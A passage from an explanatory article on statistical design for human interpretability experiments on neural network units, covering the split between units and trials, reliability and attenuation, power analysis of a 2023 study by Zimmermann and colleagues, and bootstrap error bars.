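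According to the same paper, the main reason to run each problem at least twice is to estimate the variance components, as in a pilot. With 2,520 trials and units that use none of the budget, running two trials per unit instead of one raises the standard error only from 0.80 to 0.83 points. Estimating ρ as precisely as possible would take more trials per unit, about 14 by Cohen's approximate formula if ρ is 0.09.

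### What the costs of the 2023 study imply

When the reference images are natural photographs, adding a unit takes almost no extra resources. The team runs the photographs through the network and records the activations, which can supply images for many units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that this took 9 kilowatt-hours of electricity for all nine models together. Because adding units takes so little, one trial per unit is the best choice for the model score.

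Synthetic images are more expensive. Making them for 100 units in each of seven models used about 600 kilowatt-hours and cost the team about 300 dollars, or 43 cents per unit. Crowd work cost about 12,000 dollars, or 16 cents per trial when divided by the 76,000 usable responses. This includes platform fees, pay for workers whose answers the team later excluded, and the time workers spent on instructions and practice.

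Preparing a unit therefore cost about 2.7 times as much as a trial. With the variance ratio of 10.1 from the example, k* = √(2.7 × 10.1), or about 5. The next table compares designs that each cost $434, the price of 84 units with 30 trials each at these rates. It again assumes an average score of 80% and a spread of 12 points between units.

| Trials per unit | Units | Total trials | Standard error (percentage points) |
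|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 740 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 481 | 1,443 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 356 | 1,780 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 216 | 2,160 | 1.16 |
| 30 | 84 | 2,520 | 1.51 |

With one trial per unit, the model score is now almost as imprecise as with 30, because nearly three quarters of the money goes into making images. Three to ten trials per unit give a standard error within about 5% of the lowest possible.

The cost ratio is rough because it includes electricity but not the graphics cards or the researchers' time. The images took about 2,400 hours of graphics card time, or 3.4 hours per unit. If a team rented the cards for an assumed 50 cents an hour, each unit would cost $1.71 and k* would rise to about 10. Five trials per unit would then give a standard error 7% above the optimum, and 30 trials would give one 14% above it.

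An error in the assumed spread between units also does little harm. At the original cost ratio, k* would be about 11 if units differed by 6 points and about 3 if they differed by 18. Using five trials per unit in either case would give a standard error no more than 5% above the minimum. Missing the optimum also had a small effect in a household survey in Haiti, where interviewers questioned 33 women per neighbourhood instead of the optimal 13. Aliaga and Ren calculated that this widened the confidence intervals by only 11%.

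## When more trials per unit are the better purchase

If adding units has no overhead, one trial per unit gives the most precise model score, but it tells a team almost nothing about any particular unit. More trials per unit are worthwhile when the team wants to score individual units, rank them, or count how many are hard to understand.

### Scoring a single unit

Suppose raters would get a unit right with probability p in the long run, and each of its k trials uses a new image set and a new rater. Then:

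- standard error of a unit score = √(p(1 − p)/k)

The number of other units in the study doesn't appear in this formula. For a unit with a true score of 0.8, the standard error is 40 percentage points with one trial, 12.6 with ten and 7.3 with 30. Halving the standard error always takes four times as many trials. Reusing image sets increases it slightly. If a team shows each of ten sets to three raters, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, and the sets differ by 10 points, the standard error with those 30 responses is 7.7 points.

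Even 30 trials per unit leave a wide margin of error. A unit with 24 right answers out of 30 has a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90% (by Wilson's formula, which suits scores near 100%). If two units have true scores of 70% and 80%, the measured gap between them has a standard error of 11 points with 30 trials each, which is larger than the 10-point gap. Each unit would need about 150 trials for the gap to be two standard errors wide.

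Checking whether raters do better than guessing takes fewer trials. A team could require 20 right answers out of 30. Guessers would pass about 5% of the time, and a unit with a true score of 0.8 would pass 97% of the time. With ten trials, a requirement of eight right answers would also let guessers pass about 5% of the time, but the unit with a true score of 0.8 would fail about a third of the time.

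### Ranking units

A unit's measured score is its true score plus noise, so measured scores vary more from unit to unit than true scores do. Their variance across units is σ_u² + σ_w²/k. Reliability is the share of this variance that reflects real differences between units, σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_w²/k), which simplifies to:

- reliability = k/(k + σ_w²/σ_u²)

In the running example, raters are right on 80% of trials and true unit scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, so σ_w²/σ_u² is 10.1. A team therefore needs about ten trials per unit before real differences between units account for half of the variance in their scores. The table applies the formula to a budget of 2,520 trials. The last column is the square root of the reliability, which limits correlations, as explained below.

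| Trials per unit | Units | Standard error of a unit score (points, true score 0.8) | Reliability | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,520 | 40.0 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 840 | 23.1 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 252 | 12.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 84 | 7.3 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 84 | 30 | 4.4 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

With one trial per unit, a ranking puts two randomly chosen units in the right order 57% of the time, if ties are settled by a coin toss. Assuming normally distributed scores, this rises to about 75% with ten trials per unit and 83% with 30. Getting 90% of pairs right takes about 90 trials per unit.

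Reliability depends on how much the network's units differ, as well as on the raters. With 30 trials per unit, it would be 0.88 if units differed by 18 points but only 0.41 if they differed by 6. Low reliability may therefore mean that the units are nearly equally easy to understand and there is little to rank.

### Correlating unit scores with another measure

Researchers often want to know whether human scores correlate with something they can compute, such as an automatic interpretability score. A correlation is the covariance of two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. Noise in the human scores doesn't change the covariance on average, but it increases their standard deviation, so the measured correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the human scores' reliability, an effect called attenuation. A true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as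 about 0.15 with one trial per unit, 0.35 with ten and 0.43 with 30.

Noise in human scores limits how well an automatic measure can correlate with them. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.75, even a perfect automatic score would be expected to reach a correlation of only 0.86. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) presented an automatic score for vision models that correlated well with existing human measurements. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), computed measures correlated above 0.74 with human judgements and often did better than the human participants. One participant's answers contain noise that a computed measure doesn't have, which makes the second result less surprising.

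A team can estimate the reliability of its own data by splitting it in half. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments* (2026) repeatedly divided the human ratings of each image into two groups, averaged each group and correlated the two sets of averages. The average correlation r reflects the reliability of only half the ratings, so the paper corrected it with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). In the running example, two halves of 15 trials would correlate at about 0.60, which the formula converts to 0.75, the reliability of all 30 trials.

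The second measure may be noisy too. The same researchers trained several variants of their model and used the average correlation between variants as the model's reliability. The highest correlation they could expect was then the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.75 for the human scores and an assumed 0.8 for an automatic score, the highest expected correlation is 0.77.

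Researchers can also divide a measured correlation by its ceiling to estimate the true correlation. *SCRIBE* (2026) does this for computed scores of how concepts relate to properties, using eight ratings per item from different people. It had to use uncorrected correlations for an older data set that contained only averages over participants. An interpretability study should therefore publish individual responses, or at least the reliability of its unit scores.

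Attenuation can also hide a real relation. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether units are easier to understand when they fire sparsely, for only a few kinds of image, and found no meaningful relation, nor did they find one with the local contrast of a unit's activation maps. With 30 responses per unit, noise would shrink a correlation by only about 14% under the assumptions above, so it could have hidden a weak relation but not a strong one.

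Even when unit scores are noisy, adding units can be better than adding trials if a team only wants to know whether two measures are related at all. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2. With 84 units and 30 trials each, the expected measured correlation is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.11. With 2,520 units and one trial each, the expected correlation is only 0.06, but the standard error is 0.02. The second design is better for detecting the relation because its expected correlation is three standard errors from zero, compared with 1.6 for the first.

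To measure how strongly human scores correlate with an automatic measure, the team needs more than one trial per unit, because it can't estimate the scores' reliability from one. The best number of trials per unit depends on the true correlation. With a budget of 2,520 trials and a true correlation of 0.3, the estimate corrected for unreliability has a standard error of about 0.08 with either two or ten trials per unit, and 0.12 with 30. If the true correlation is 0.9, the standard error is about 0.13 with two trials, 0.05 with ten and 0.04 with 30. These figures come from large-sample formulas that assume normally distributed scores and an automatic measure without noise. Ten trials per unit is a reasonable choice when the team doesn't know what correlation to expect.

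### Counting poorly interpretable units

A team might want to know what share of a model's units people can't make sense of, for example those with a true score below 0.6. If true scores in the running example are normally distributed, 4.8% of units fall below 0.6. Noise spreads the measured scores more widely, so a larger share of them falls below 0.6.

| Trials per unit | Standard deviation of measured scores (points) | Apparent share below 0.6 |
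|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.0 | 12.0% |
| 30 | 13.9 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 12.6 | 5.6% |
| Unlimited | 12.0 | 4.8% |

With 252 units and ten trials each, about 30 units (12%) would appear poorly interpretable when only about 12 (5%) are. Testing more units with ten trials each would make the 12% estimate more precise but no closer to the true 5%.

The normal approximation doesn't account for two features of the scores. First, scores can't exceed 1, so their distribution is probably lopsided. A beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, with the same average and nearly the same spread puts 7.1% of true scores below 0.6. Second, a score from ten trials can only be a multiple of 0.1. Under the beta distribution, 9.1% of units would get five or fewer trials right and 18.4% would get six or fewer, so the reported share would roughly double if the team counted units that scored exactly 0.6.

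Test designers have dealt with this problem since the 1960s, when Frederic Lord tried to estimate how ability varies across a population in which each person had answered only a few questions. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem as tossing N different coins t times each. It measures error as the average distance the estimated probabilities of heads would have to move to match the true distribution. If every coin is fair, estimating 0.45 for all of them gives an error of 0.05, while estimating 0 for half and 1 for the other half gives an error of 0.5.

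With t trials per unit, a histogram of raw scores has an error of about 1/√t that remains however many units are added. Maximum likelihood estimation does better. It finds the distribution of true scores that makes the observed counts (how many units got no trials right, how many got one, and so on) most probable. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/t when t is small compared with the logarithm of N, the number of units. With more trials per unit, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(t log N), so extra units then help only a little.

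The number of trials per unit, t, also limits accuracy. Vinayak and colleagues cite a proof that, for any method, some distributions of true scores give an expected error above 1/(4t), no matter how many units are tested. This bound is 25 points with one trial per unit, 2.5 points with ten and 0.8 points with 30. It describes the worst case for estimating the whole distribution, so a particular network may be easier to measure.

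A team can test some units more often than others. *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* (2019) studies how to estimate the share of coins that are of one kind when the number of flips can depend on earlier results. An interpretability team could similarly stop testing units that raters clearly understand and give the doubtful ones more trials.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis of people choosing between AI outputs that screening prompts first and then focusing on the informative ones helps only if the signal is concentrated in some of the prompts. If the signal is spread thinly over all of them, allocating judgements proportionally is safest. A search for a few very obscure units seems closer to the concentrated case. The team should score the selected units on new trials, because many of them got low scores partly through bad luck.

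### Shrinking unit scores towards the average

A very low or very high unit score is usually partly luck. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each score towards the model's average m:

- shrunken score = m + reliability × (unit score − m)

If the average score is 0.8 and raters got a unit right on five of ten trials, with a reliability of 0.5, the shrunken score is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. With 15 right answers out of 30, the raw score is still 0.5, but the reliability rises to 0.75 and the shrunken score is 0.58. If a unit has had only one trial and the rater got it wrong, its estimate falls only from 0.80 to 0.73.

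The results for other units should change the estimate for a given unit. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) gives an example with many coins, each flipped twice. About a quarter land heads twice, a quarter tails twice, and the rest once each way. Fair coins would produce this same pattern, so 0.5 is a better estimate of each coin's chance of heads than the share of heads in its own two flips. Those shares would suggest that a quarter of the coins always land heads and a quarter always land tails. The statistician Charles Stein first described this effect, for averages of normally distributed data.

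In the running example, shrinkage reduces the typical error of a unit score from 12.1 to 8.5 points with ten trials, and from 7.0 to 6.0 with 30. It requires no extra judgements, but the team needs enough repeated trials to estimate the reliability.

Shrinkage is only a partial remedy. If every unit has the same number of trials, shrinkage applies the same rule to every score, so the ranking and any correlation with another measure do not change. It also distorts the scores of unusual units. If raters can only guess on a unit, its expected shrunken score after ten trials is 0.65, which overstates its interpretability.

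A team also cannot count poorly interpretable units from shrunken scores, because these vary less than the true scores. If 4.8% of true scores are below 0.6, then with ten trials per unit, 12% of raw scores but only 0.9% of shrunken scores would fall below 0.6. With 30 trials, 2.7% of shrunken scores would. To estimate the true share, the team has to estimate the distribution of true scores, for example by maximum likelihood.

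### Studies of people rating AI outputs

Teams that ask people to rate AI outputs must also choose between more items and more ratings per item, and some studies favour more ratings per item even for comparing two models. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies estimate different things.

The evidence for more units in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* comes from professional translators who marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese machine translation systems. Three people rated every output. The researchers simulated smaller studies by sampling these ratings and calculated how often all the significant differences between systems in one simulated study pointed the same way in another. By this measure, rating more outputs once beat rating fewer outputs twice on the same budget for both language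 pairs.

The researchers drew new documents for every simulated study in this comparison. Reusing the same documents would have made the double-rated studies share more of their ratings and so look more stable than they were. The result applies to rankings of systems by average score, and the researchers tested no more than two ratings per item. They also cite a 2015 study in which Graham and colleagues concluded that an accurate score for an individual translation requires at least 15 ratings.

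The main evidence for collecting more trials per unit comes from simulations. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, such as five ratings for each of 107,620 social media comments. It then simulated a large pool of raters, a model A that answers exactly as the raters do, and a slightly distorted model B. A good study design should show that A is better.

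The best design depended on the metric used to compare the models. Collecting many responses per item worked better for mean absolute error, which is the distance between the model's average response and the raters' average response on each item, averaged over items. With 1,000 items, this metric needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance. Adding items worked better for a metric that counted the items on which model A came closer to the raters than model B did.

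A made-up example shows why measuring the absolute error requires more trials per item. Suppose responses to an item have a standard deviation of 0.2, and model B's responses are 0.1 too high on every item. The team can collect 2,500 responses from each model and 2,500 from raters.

| Items | Responses per item | Mean absolute error of A | Mean absolute error of B | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
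| 2,500 | 1 | 0.226 | 0.240 | About 3 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.023 | 0.100 | About 12 |

With one response per item, even the perfect model A appears to be off by 0.226, because two random responses to an item usually differ. This noise doesn't cancel when the team averages over items, since a distance is never negative, and it hides most of B's real error. If the team compared the average responses instead, positive and negative noise would cancel, and both designs would detect B's shift equally well.

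An interpretability team would have this problem if it checked an automatic measure by its mean absolute distance from human unit scores. In the running example, a perfect measure would appear to be off by about 10 points with 10 trials per unit and 6 points with 30.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended these simulations to ratings in categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For one strength of distortion, the table gives the smallest total number of responses that produced a significant difference, and the best number of responses per item at that total. Accuracy means agreement with the most common human answer. Total variation measures how far a model's distribution of answers is from the raters'.

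| Data set | Answer options | Accuracy: total responses | Accuracy: best number per item | Total variation: total responses | Total variation: best number per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 5 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 12 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

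One or two responses per item were best for accuracy in four of the five data sets. The exception has twelve answer options, and the number of options seems to matter. In simulations where one option was more common than the others, the best number of responses per item for accuracy rose from 1 with two options to 10 with five and 80 with twelve. Presumably, it takes more responses to identify the most common answer when there are more options. The interpretability task has only two options, the case where one response per item was best in these simulations. It also has a known right answer, so it needs no vote.

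For total variation, collecting more responses per item made the models easier to tell apart but did not make the estimates more precise. The confidence intervals were narrowest with one to eight responses per item, but the results were more significant with larger numbers. The same happens in the made-up example, where the gap between the models grows faster than its standard error.

Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the findings in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They recommend collecting more items to test agreement with the majority, and more ratings per item to capture the range of opinion. They also write that the usual one to five raters per item are often not enough. The table supports this for the range of opinion, but mostly not for agreement with the majority. The evidence is also limited to simulations, because the researchers' laboratory couldn't afford to collect new ratings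 to test the recommended designs.

Accounting for who gave each rating can further increase the best number of ratings per item. Pandita and colleagues compared simulations that kept the same raters across all items with ones that drew raters separately for each item. On the DICES conversations, keeping the same raters raised the best number for mean absolute error from 40 to 100, the largest number they tried. On the toxicity ratings, where the same people had rated batches of comments, it rose from 9 to 20. For accuracy, the best number stayed at 40 on DICES and at 1 on the toxicity ratings. These values are rough because, above ten, they tried only multiples of 20.

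The design explains at least part of the increase on DICES. In the simulation that kept the same raters, everyone rated every item, so the number of ratings per item equalled the number of people in the study. One rating per item would have meant relying on one person's judgement for every item. This reason for collecting more ratings per item mostly doesn't apply to crowd studies, which limit how many trials each person does.

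The model score is an average, so the findings about the range of opinion don't apply to it. Those findings matter more when there is no fixed standard for judging the raters' answers. For example, if raters describe a feature in their own words, a team needs several descriptions of the same feature to measure how well the raters agree.

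## Setting sample sizes by power analysis

The formulas for splitting a budget apply once its size is fixed. Researchers can set that size with a power analysis, as Zimmermann and colleagues did when they chose 84 units and 30 trials per unit. Their appendix gives enough detail to check most of the calculation.

### Power, effect size and significance level

Two models that are equally easy to understand will get slightly different scores by chance. A significance test calculates the p-value of the observed gap, and researchers call the gap significant if the p-value is below the significance level α, a limit they set in advance. With α = 0.05, one in twenty comparisons between such models produces a false alarm.

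A test can also miss a real gap. The probability of a miss is β, and power is 1 − β, the probability of finding the gap. Power depends on how large the gap is compared with the variation between unit scores. Cohen's d measures this relative size, called the effect size, as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

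If a team compares the average scores of two models, the number of units it needs from each is roughly:

- n = 2 × (z_α + z_power)² / d²

Here z_α is how many standard errors the observed gap must reach to be significant, and z_power is the extra margin the true gap needs for the desired share of studies to reach significance. For a two-sided test with α = 0.01 and 95% power, these values are 2.58 and 1.64. Because d is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many units.

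### How the pilot led to 86 units

Zimmermann and colleagues ran a pilot with GoogLeNet and a robust ResNet-50, a version trained to withstand small image changes designed to fool it. The raters were the first authors and other members of the laboratory. The proportion of correct answers differed by 0.1 between the models, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the effect size d was 0.67.

The team also decided that a gap of 10 percentage points would matter in practice, regardless of statistical significance. This is a better reason to plan around 10 points than the pilot result, because a gap measured in a small pilot is noisy.

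They expected most unit scores to lie between 0.5 and 1 and so not to follow a normal distribution. They planned to use the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every unit of one model with every unit of the other and counts how often the first has the higher score. This happens in half of the pairs if the models are equal, and in 68% if d is 0.67 and the scores are normally distributed.

They set α to 0.01 so that they could run up to five tests while keeping the overall significance level at 0.05. Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the overall level by the number of tests (0.05/5 = 0.01). The appendix also gives a "β-level of 0.95", which must mean a power of 95%, because fewer than ten units per model would be enough if β itself were 0.95.

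With these settings, their software returned 86 units per model. The formula above gives 80, and a correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data raises this to 82. The remaining increase comes from using the Mann-Whitney test, which is about 95.5% as efficient as a comparison of averages when scores are normally distributed, according to the *G * Power 3.1 manual* (2017). Dividing 82 by 0.955 gives about 86.

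The figure of 86 therefore still depends on scores being normally distributed, although the test doesn't. At the lowest possible efficiency, which the manual gives as 86.4%, the requirement would rise to 95 units.

A team can estimate power without relying on a standard distribution by simulating its study. Real Statistics' *Mann-Whitney Power* describes how to generate many artificial data sets, run the test on each, and count how often the difference is significant. In its example with two samples of ten, the estimated power was 55% with 20 simulations and 51.4% with 10,000. For an interpretability study, the simulation could include lopsided scores, units with tied scores, and raters who each judge many units.

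### From 86 units to 63 raters

The power analysis does not account for trial noise in each unit's score. Zimmermann and colleagues handled that noise separately. They accepted a standard deviation of 0.1 in each unit's estimated score and concluded that this required 30 independent trials per unit.

The team's criterion requires fewer than 30 trials per unit. Setting √(p(1 − p)/k) to 0.1 gives 25 trials for a unit with a true score of 0.5, the noisiest case, and 16 for a unit with a true score of 0.8. The team doesn't explain in the appendix why it chose 30, but the number divides evenly into ten image sets with three responses each. The team prepared 20 sets per unit and kept the other ten for a later experiment.

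They then decided how many trials to give each rater. Every new rater must be paid for time spent on instructions and practice, which favours long sessions, but a tired or frustrated rater may start guessing. Earlier work had used up to 24 trials per person. The team chose 40 real trials, plus 15 for instruction and attention checks.

Eighty-six units with 30 trials each would have required 64.5 raters. Reducing the units to 84 gave 2,520 trials and exactly 63 raters per model. Under the original assumptions, this reduction lowers power only from 95.1% to 94.5%.

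### Which units the model score represents

A power analysis gives the number of units to sample, but the sampling method determines which population the score describes. Convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers, so those layers would dominate a simple random sample. To avoid this, Zimmermann and colleagues first picked a layer, giving each eligible layer the same chance, and then drew a unit from it.

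The model score therefore estimates an average that weights every layer equally. Suppose a network has one layer of 100 units with an average score of 0.9 and another of 900 units with an average of 0.7. Drawing layers first gives an expected model score of 0.80, but the average over all 1,000 units is 0.72.

The eligible layers also differed between architectures, so comparing two architectures partly means comparing different kinds of unit. The team left out the first convolutional layers because researchers can inspect their filters directly. They used only the last layers of each building block in GoogLeNet, and only the feedforward layers in vision transformers (ViTs).

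A layer's position did little to predict how well raters understood its units, except in two models pre-trained with CLIP on 400 million images. In those two, later layers tended to score higher, with a rank correlation between position and score of 0.39 for the CLIP ResNet and 0.64 for the CLIP ViT. Later layers of a ResNet are also wider, so a simple random draw would probably have given the CLIP ResNet a higher score.

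A team can use such a sample to estimate the result for all eligible units by weighting each unit by the size of its layer, but the weighting makes the estimate less precise. Suppose half of the 84 units come from layers of 64 units and half from layers of 512. Each unit from a large layer then counts eight times as much as one from a small layer, and the weighted average is only about as precise as an ordinary average of 52 units.

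### Noise in the pilot and the number of tests

Choosing the number of units and the number of trials separately makes it unclear whether the calculation already includes trial noise. The pilot's standard deviation of 0.15 probably includes some, because each unit's score came from a limited number of trials. If raters were right on 80% of trials and each unit had ten trials, the true standard deviation between units would be 0.085. With 30 trials per unit, it would be 0.13. In either case, the sample size of 86 units already allows for trial noise, as long as the main study has at least as many trials per unit as the pilot.

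If 0.15 were instead the true spread, trial noise would add to it. With 30 trials per unit, the standard deviation of measured scores would be 0.165, and the study would need 103 units. A team can avoid this ambiguity by first estimating the variance components and then calculating d from the full variance of a unit score, σ_u² + σ_w²/k.

The plan also allowed for only five tests, but nine models make 36 pairs. A Bonferroni correction for all 36 would require 114 units per model. With 84 units, the chance of detecting a 10-point gap between a given pair would be about 83%. For their final analysis, Zimmermann and colleagues used the somewhat less strict Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next smallest with 0.05/35, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

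### The result for nine models

The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Zimmermann and colleagues thought larger models or more training data might make units easier to understand, for example because a larger network has room to give each concept its own unit.

With natural reference images, all nine models scored about 80%, and most differences between pairs of models were not significant. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were not easier to understand.

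Synthetic references gave lower scores for all seven models tested with them. With these references, the robust ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than every other model except GoogLeNet. The two pilot models therefore did not differ significantly in this condition, although the pilot had suggested a 10-point gap.

The team concluded that the models had no practically relevant differences. They also observed that ConvNeXt and ViT, the newest designs, did worse than GoogLeNet with natural references. All the scores were near 80%, so that gap is probably smaller than the 10 points they had defined as relevant.

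### What the study can say about smaller gaps

A study designed to find a 10-point gap will usually miss a much smaller one. The table gives the chance of a significant result with 84 units per model, using the pilot's standard deviation of 0.15, the Mann-Whitney test and α = 0.01.

| True gap (points) | Cohen's d | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 31% |
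| 7 | 0.47 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 95% |

The software can also run the calculation in reverse, which is called a sensitivity analysis in G*Power. With 84 units per model, the smallest gap the study would detect 80% of the time is about 8 points.

A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal. A confidence interval is more informative because it shows which gaps the data rule out. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two model scores has a standard error of 0.15 × √(2/84), or 2.3 points, and a 95% interval extends about 4.5 points either side. For ResNet-50's lead of 3 points over ViT-B/32, the interval runs from −1.5 to 7.5 points. This rules out a 10-point gap, but the models could be equal or differ by 5 points.

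A significant result can also exaggerate a small true gap. At α = 0.01, the observed gap must be at least about 6 points to be significant, so if the true gap is 3 points, any significant result will be at least about twice the real difference.

### Redoing the calculation for a 3-point gap

With the pilot's standard deviation, a gap of 0.03 corresponds to a d of 0.2. The original settings then require 935 units per model instead of 86. At 30 trials per unit, that is 28,050 trials and about 700 raters per model, roughly 11 times as many as in the actual study.

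The team can avoid most of this increase if it only wants to compare the models' average scores. The next table shows what each model then needs for 95% power at α = 0.01 in the running example, where the average score is 80% and the spread between units is 12 points.

| Trials per unit | Units for a 10-point gap | Trials for a 10-point gap | Units for a 3-point gap | Trials for a 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
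| 1 | 571 | 571 | 6,334 | 6,334 |
| 3 | 225 | 675 | 2,492 | 7,476 |
| 10 | 104 | 1,040 | 1,147 | 11,470 |
| 30 | 69 | 2,070 | 763 | 22,890 |

The last row has 763 units rather than 935 mainly because measured scores in the running example have a standard deviation of 13.9 points, compared with 15 in the pilot. With one trial per unit, GoogLeNet would actually require somewhat fewer than 6,334 units, because that is most of the network's 7,000 units.

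Differences between raters add to these totals. If each model has its own raters, who differ by 5 points and do 40 trials each, every design needs about 360 more trials per model to detect a 10-point gap and about 4,000 more to detect a 3-point gap. Studies of small gaps therefore have good reason to use the same raters for both models, as the pilot did.

Even to detect a 10-point gap, a design with 30 trials per unit needs 3.6 times as many trials in total as a design with one trial per unit, before counting differences between raters. Comparing models therefore doesn't justify using 30 trials per unit, but the study's second aim of providing unit scores for developing automatic measures does.

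Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* reports that the group's later automatic score reproduces the ranking of models in these data. Checking that ranking requires only a score for each model, but checking how well the automatic score rates individual units requires a reliable human score for each unit.

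## Bootstrapping error bars and checking convergence

Before a study starts, a power analysis predicts how precise it will be. After collecting responses, a team can estimate the precision from the data, usually with the bootstrap. Zimmermann and colleagues used the bootstrap to calculate error bars for their nine models. The method takes only a few lines of code, but the result depends heavily on what the team resamples.

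### The algorithm

The bootstrap imitates repetitions of the whole study by drawing new samples from the existing data. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives the procedure for n independent observations:

1. Draw n observations at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the score of this resample.
3. Repeat both steps many times, for example 10,000.
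4. Take the standard deviation of the 10,000 scores as the standard error. The range of the middle 95% is the percentile interval.

In his example, a student timed the commercials in ten half-hours of television and got an average of 9.21 minutes. The resampled averages had a standard deviation of 0.42, and their middle 95% ran from 8.38 to 9.99 minutes.

The bootstrap adds little for a model score, because the standard error is the standard deviation of the unit scores divided by √n. It is more useful for statistics without a simple formula, such as the medians that Colin and colleagues report.

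### Four ways to resample the same data

The procedure assumes independent observations, but responses that share a unit or a rater are not independent. In the invented data below, four raters each gave one click score to each of four units.

| Unit | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Unit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
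| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The model score is 0.6. A team could resample these data in four ways:

- Single responses: draw 16 responses from the 16 in the table, ignoring units and raters.
- Whole units: draw four units and keep all the responses to each. If the draw is A, A, B and D, the score is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.4)/4 = 0.675.
- Units, then responses: draw four units, then draw four responses with replacement from each.
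- Units and raters: draw four units and, separately, four raters, and keep the responses where they meet. If unit A comes up twice and rater 1 three times, A's score of 1.0 from that rater counts six times.

With so few data, the result of unlimited resampling can be calculated exactly:

| What the team resamples | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Single responses | 5.0 |
| Whole units | 7.9 |
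| Units, then responses | 8.5 |
| Units and raters | 9.0 |

If units and raters are both random samples, the variance components estimated from these data by analysis of variance imply a standard error of 9.4 points. All four bootstrap estimates are lower, partly because the bootstrap underestimates variation in very small samples.

### Why resampling single responses fails

Resampling single responses ignores which ones came from the same unit, so the resamples vary as if every response came from a different unit. In the running example, with an intraclass correlation of 0.09 and 84 units with 30 trials each, this method gives a standard error of 0.80 points. The correct value is 1.51, about 1.9 times as large (the square root of the design effect). A 95% interval based on 0.80 would contain the true score only about 70% of the time.

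*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports much the same result from a simulation of text classifier accuracy, in which people correspond to units and their texts to trials. With 5 to 50 people, about 30 texts each and an intraclass correlation of about 0.1, a 95% interval that ignored the grouping contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time.

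Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, derives the size of the error when observations share both rows and columns of a table, as responses share units and raters. For N responses in total:

- true variance = (ν_u σ_u² + ν_r σ_r² + σ_e²)/N
- variance from resampling single responses ≈ (σ_u² + σ_r² + σ_e²)/N

Here ν_u is the number of responses about the same unit, averaged over all responses, and ν_r is the corresponding average for raters. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, ν_u is 30 and ν_r is 40, so resampling single responses would capture only a thirtieth of the unit term and a fortieth of the rater term. In Owen's example of 100 million Netflix film ratings, the averages are about 56,200 for films and 646 for customers.

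### Whole units, or units and then responses?

*Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) recommends resampling data the same way they were generated. If a study sampled schools and then students within them, researchers should resample both, but if the schools were fixed, they should resample only the students. An interpretability team that wants to describe only the 84 units it tested would therefore keep those units and resample the responses within each.

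Resampling units and then responses within each unit counts trial noise twice, even when the team sampled both units and trials. Resampling whole units already reproduces the full variance between measured unit scores, σ_u² + σ_w²/k, which includes trial noise. Drawing new responses within each unit then adds almost another σ_w²/k. In the running example, this makes the standard error about 11% too large with 30 trials per unit and about 23% too large with three.

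Hesterberg (2005) makes this argument in *Stratified Bootstrap question*, an R mailing list thread about patients sampled within clinics, and concludes that it favours resampling only the clinics. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proves that resampling whole items gives valid intervals in large samples if the items are independent. Resampling whole units is therefore the usual choice for a model score. The resampled units keep their image sets, so the error bar includes differences between image sets without an extra step.

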